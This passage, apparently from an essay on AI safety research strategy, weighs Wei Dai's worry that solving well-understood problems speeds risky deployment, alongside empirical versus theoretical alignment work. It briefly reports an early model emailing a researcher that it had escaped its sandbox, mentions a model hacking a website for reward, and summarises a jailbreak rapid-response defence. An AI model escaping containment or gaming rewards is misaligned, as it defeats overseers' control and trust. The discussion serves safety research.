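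If leaders wait for a solution to the understood problem, they normally release the AI in year 8, when both problems are solved. But if the fellows solve the understood problem early, leaders release the AI in year 5 with the obscure problem still open. If leaders don't wait, they release it in year 5 whatever the fellows do.

| Chance that leaders wait | Risk with no new fellows | Fellows work on the understood problem | Fellows work on the obscure problem |
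|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

If leaders never wait, the fellows do the most good by working on the understood problem. If leaders are 80% likely to wait, the same work raises the risk from 6% to 10%, as Dai fears. With these numbers, working on the understood problem does harm only if the chance of waiting is above two-thirds. That threshold would be lower if obscure problems made up more of the danger.

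### Do companies wait?

One reader of Dai's essay doubted the first step, calling it "the halt assumption." The reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another reader expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe.

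Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are a good test because every developer understands the problem. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, yet companies sell them. SecurityBrief UK reports that when Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model worldwide, it also published a draft framework for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic seems to expect to manage the problem for some time without solving it.

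Companies do sometimes withhold models over safety concerns. An April 2026 article by Kai Williams, reprinted by Fred Talks (2026), discussed why Anthropic considered its latest model too dangerous to release. An early version had emailed Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, to say that it had broken out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 a year earlier is an intermediate case. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes preparing stronger defences against misuse and theft because the company expected its next models to be more likely to reach a danger threshold. Anthropic then released Opus 4 with those protections. On this evidence, companies may wait to release a model until they have adequate defences, which can be long before anyone has solved the underlying problem.

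Dai answered such cases by restating the argument in terms of problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". This avoids the counterexamples but narrows the claim considerably. Most alignment experiments concern problems that wouldn't delay a release, so solving them wouldn't bring one forward. It is also hard to know in advance which problems will cause a delay.

### Other replies to Dai

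Solving some understood problems may help researchers solve obscure ones. Dai attributes a version of this reply to Paul Christiano, who founded ARC. In that version, researchers may need to align current models to learn how to align much more capable ones. Dai questions how strong that dependence is, and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that would be safer to work on. If the dependence is real, the fellows' work on the understood problem in the numerical example would also bring forward the solution to the obscure one, and much of the harm would disappear.

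Another commenter thought Dai's division was too sharp, because working on a solution may be a good way to help leaders who half understand a problem understand the rest. A sceptic suspected that people neglect many obscure problems for good reason. The sceptic also thought that most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until humans had an advanced AI that they could still correct, but that would leave open who gets to correct it.

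One reader worried that work on understood problems often makes obscure ones worse, and was less concerned about earlier deployment. The reader's main example was training models on human ratings, which can reward answers that only look right.

Dai applied the argument to frontier companies in a later discussion, after someone proposed discouraging people from working for them, even on alignment. Dai thought the proposal made sense, since alignment work there "will almost by definition be work on legible problems". But Dai would make exceptions for people who can explain why their work isn't on legible problems or is still worth doing, and for those trying to make obscure problems clear to their colleagues.

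These exceptions could cover much of what company mentors do. Before the paper on subliminal learning, few developers would have worried that a model could pass on misaligned behaviour through strings of numbers. The fellows who showed this made an obscure problem easy for a company to understand, which by Dai's reasoning is among the most useful things they could have done. Dai's argument therefore mainly gives company mentors a reason to choose different experiments, and only sometimes a reason to prefer theory.

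### The case for empirical work at companies

Experiments can show researchers that they are wrong. Kidd said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast in January 2026 that, judging by the previous 10 to 20 years, mathematics and theory alone had apparently not been enough to make AI safe, and that most fields like this one need theory and experiment to inform each other. Researchers also could not do an interesting experiment on debate between AI systems until the models were good enough at debating, and Kidd thought the same was true of AI control.

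An experiment may still answer a question that doesn't matter. A commenter on *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* argued that safety non-profits get their feedback mainly from funders, AI companies and the local status hierarchy, which the companies now largely control. If so, fellows will learn quickly whether a technique works on a test, but they will often rely on people at those companies to tell them whether the test matters.

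Company mentors also know things that nobody has written down. Someone who has trained large models can often tell whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, and whether a proposed method would be too slow for a real training run. One defender of the present mix argued that people with no technical skill produce ungrounded ideas, and that good alignment research increasingly requires complicated training setups. Another researcher doubted that most good alignment research needs them.

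Researchers don't always need to be at a frontier company to gain this knowledge. According to Kidd, people can do excellent interpretability research on openly available models, which are roughly as capable as the best models of a year or so earlier. Oversight researchers have a greater need for the newest models because they want to know when a weaker model can no longer supervise a stronger one. Fellows at Anthropic mostly use public tools, so they benefit from a company mentor largely through good advice.

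The mentor's employer matters more when a fellow's result is ready to use. Anthropic credits a fellow with a method for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and calls this work "a key component" of the safeguards it deployed at AI Safety Level 3, the level it also applied to Opus 4. *Rapid Response* (2024) matches this description, and one of its authors had funding from MATS, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

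The paper assumes that people will keep finding jailbreaks. After seeing a few examples of a new attack, defenders use a model to generate many similar ones, a step the paper calls jailbreak proliferation. They can then train a filter on these examples to block the whole class of attacks. In the paper's tests, this made the attacks much less successful, including variants the filter had not seen, and only modestly increased refusals of harmless requests. In a later account of its safeguards, Anthropic lists "a range of rapid response options".

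An outside researcher could have invented the method, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood gave feedback on the project's direction. But a company that already needs such a method can use it quickly, while no company already needs a proof about trust between reasoning processes.

It also illustrates Dai's worry. AI helping terrorists is one of the best-understood problems on Dai's list, and Anthropic had made safeguards like these a condition of releasing sufficiently dangerous models. The fellow's work may have made Opus 4 safer and also made it easier to release. Which effect was larger depends on whether Anthropic would otherwise have waited, used a different safeguard or released the model with weaker ones, and the public documents don't show what it would have done.

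Habryka doubts that applied safety work at the companies has achieved much. Habryka considers Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, about as aligned as Anthropic's models and as likely to be safe if scaled up to superintelligence. Kidd replied that Anthropic's safety work was worth more than nothing and that more people should be doing it. Neither offered measurements. Even if the two companies' models behave equally well, Moonshot could have learned from methods that Anthropic and others published, in which case the comparison would show that the work had spread.

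Another commenter made a more modest defence, arguing that training models to behave well and monitoring them for bad behaviour reduces the risk even if it doesn't solve alignment. If AI improves fairly slowly, researchers get more chances to catch early scheming and more time to use mostly aligned models for safety research.

Time is also limited. In January 2026, Kidd was using a median forecast of 2033 for human-level AI, with a 20% chance by 2028. Kidd thought people should concentrate on the earlier scenarios because they are more dangerous. A theory that takes fifteen years to become useful would arrive too late in most of those scenarios, while a better monitor could help next year.

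Christiano sees similar urgency but draws a different conclusion. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), a post about coming back to lead the organisation, puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. In that case, Christiano thinks good empirical work would probably give people months or years to find something better. But they would spend much of that time dealing with emergencies, and AI systems might still be producing conceptual "slop", so it would help if somebody had already done the conceptual thinking.

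ARC plans to use its explanations of neural networks to predict when a model will stop behaving well. Christiano gives this plan about a 10% chance of fully succeeding in time, and estimates that ARC's next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. That is a large effect for one small organisation, if the estimate is roughly right. Christiano also thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2033 could therefore reasonably choose to work at ARC.

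But Christiano thinks a large majority of alignment work should aim at scientific understanding, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. That would fit with most fellows running experiments, as long as some places remain for people who want to do something else.

### Whether AI makes theory cheaper

Theory fits badly into short programmes partly because proofs are slow to produce, but in 2026 AI systems made many proofs much faster. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers would have recommended it to a leading mathematics journal without hesitation. More AI proofs followed that summer, including the construction of a non-sofic group,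 an infinite structure that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense.

Some alignment researchers had hoped for better AI theorem provers. After the success of AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, one wrote that good enough proof assistants would "supercharge agent foundations research". Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) already use AI extensively in their technical work, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of that work as possible.

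But proving a theorem is often not the hard part. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis recalls knowing at once that a certain theorem was true and would be straightforward to prove. The hard part had been sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding concepts that made it easy to state.

This difficulty may be worse in alignment. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post by an academic mathematician, considered many of the field's theoretical problems either ill-defined or too hard. For example, some theories of decision-making need a way to reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Researchers can't prove much about this until they decide what such reasoning should look like, which is a philosophical question. The commenter wanted researchers to state these problems in a solvable form that keeps them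 relevant to AI.

AI can also help state problems. Another mathematician in the discussion had used Claude and GPT to generate over 100 pages of open problems in AI safety, sorted into eight research agendas. This gives mathematicians plenty to work on, but someone still has to decide which solutions would make an AI system safer.

How much time AI saves a theorist depends on which parts of the work take longest. Suppose the mathematician who studies trust between reasoning processes has to try ten definitions before finding a good one. Each takes a week to think of and three weeks to check for interesting consequences, so the work takes 40 weeks. If AI can do each check in a day, the total falls to about 12 weeks, which would fit into a MATS fellowship. But if each definition takes three weeks to think of and one to check, the total falls only to about 32 weeks.

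Faster checking could also improve the mathematician's judgement. A mathematician who learns within a day that a definition is trivial, because it makes every process trust every other, will try more definitions and get a better sense of what makes them fail. But the mathematician can't use an AI system that only proves theorems to find out whether a definition captures the kind of trust that matters between real AI systems.

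Experiments are also getting cheaper, so theory may not become more competitive. Anthropic found in 2026 that AI agents could devise ways to reduce particular alignment failures, and that the best of these outperformed experienced researchers' ideas. Those agents had a score to improve, and agents seem to do worse without one. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study that gave frontier agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

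AI therefore seems to save the most time on work that is easy to check, whether a proof or an experiment. This makes people who can choose the right question more valuable, which is why employers expect to want more Connectors. Habryka's complaint also becomes more pressing, because a programme that selects for execution selects for the part of research that AI is taking over fastest.

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that senior mathematicians are also leaving for frontier companies, and that Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, went to work on safety at OpenAI. If many others do the same, companies may become more interested in theory, although the author worries that some are going without having thought about existential risk for even five minutes.

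### Where the two sides part

Theoretical work may still be worth doing even if powerful AI is expected soon. Kidd, who generally favours empirical work, thinks that AI labour might compress decades of alignment research into a short period, and that people should therefore keep developing plans that would otherwise take until the 2060s. A half-finished theory could then be valuable because researchers could hand it over to AI systems. This works only if those systems can do trustworthy conceptual research in time, which Christiano is less confident about.

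A second disagreement is about how much researchers can learn about later models from current ones. Christiano thinks their 2016 description of advanced AI fits the systems of 2026 well, and expects at most similar changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. This seems to support studying current models, though Christiano also doubts that watching methods fail will inspire better ones, because a model that hacks a website to earn reward and one that tries to take over a government could be doing much the same thing at different levels of ability. Researchers could see the problem clearly in today's models without knowing how to fix it.

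Christiano thinks existing methods could in principle be enough in the other 70–80% of cases, and that the danger is that companies will apply them badly. For those cases, the field needs many careful experimenters, preferably close to the people who train the models. A critic replying to Christiano saw little sign that the methods work even now, and thought most of what people call alignment technique is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the critic is right, adding more experimenters looks much less useful.

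The sides also disagree about whether companies act on what they learn. A commenter argued to Dai that markets will select only the alignment research that makes AI more profitable. A company leader who wanted to slow down would face pressure from investors, and could be replaced or fall behind competitors. Dai was unsure how much of the problem is a conflict of interest and how much is honest error, but thought that solving it would require governments to override the market somehow. Kidd also thinks slowing the race is ultimately a job for governments.

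Anthropic's use of the rapid-response method shows that a fellow's work can change what a company does. But the method helped Anthropic release a product, so the company had a commercial reason to adopt it. If a company delayed a profitable model for months because of a fellow's finding, that would be much stronger evidence that companies act on what their fellows discover.
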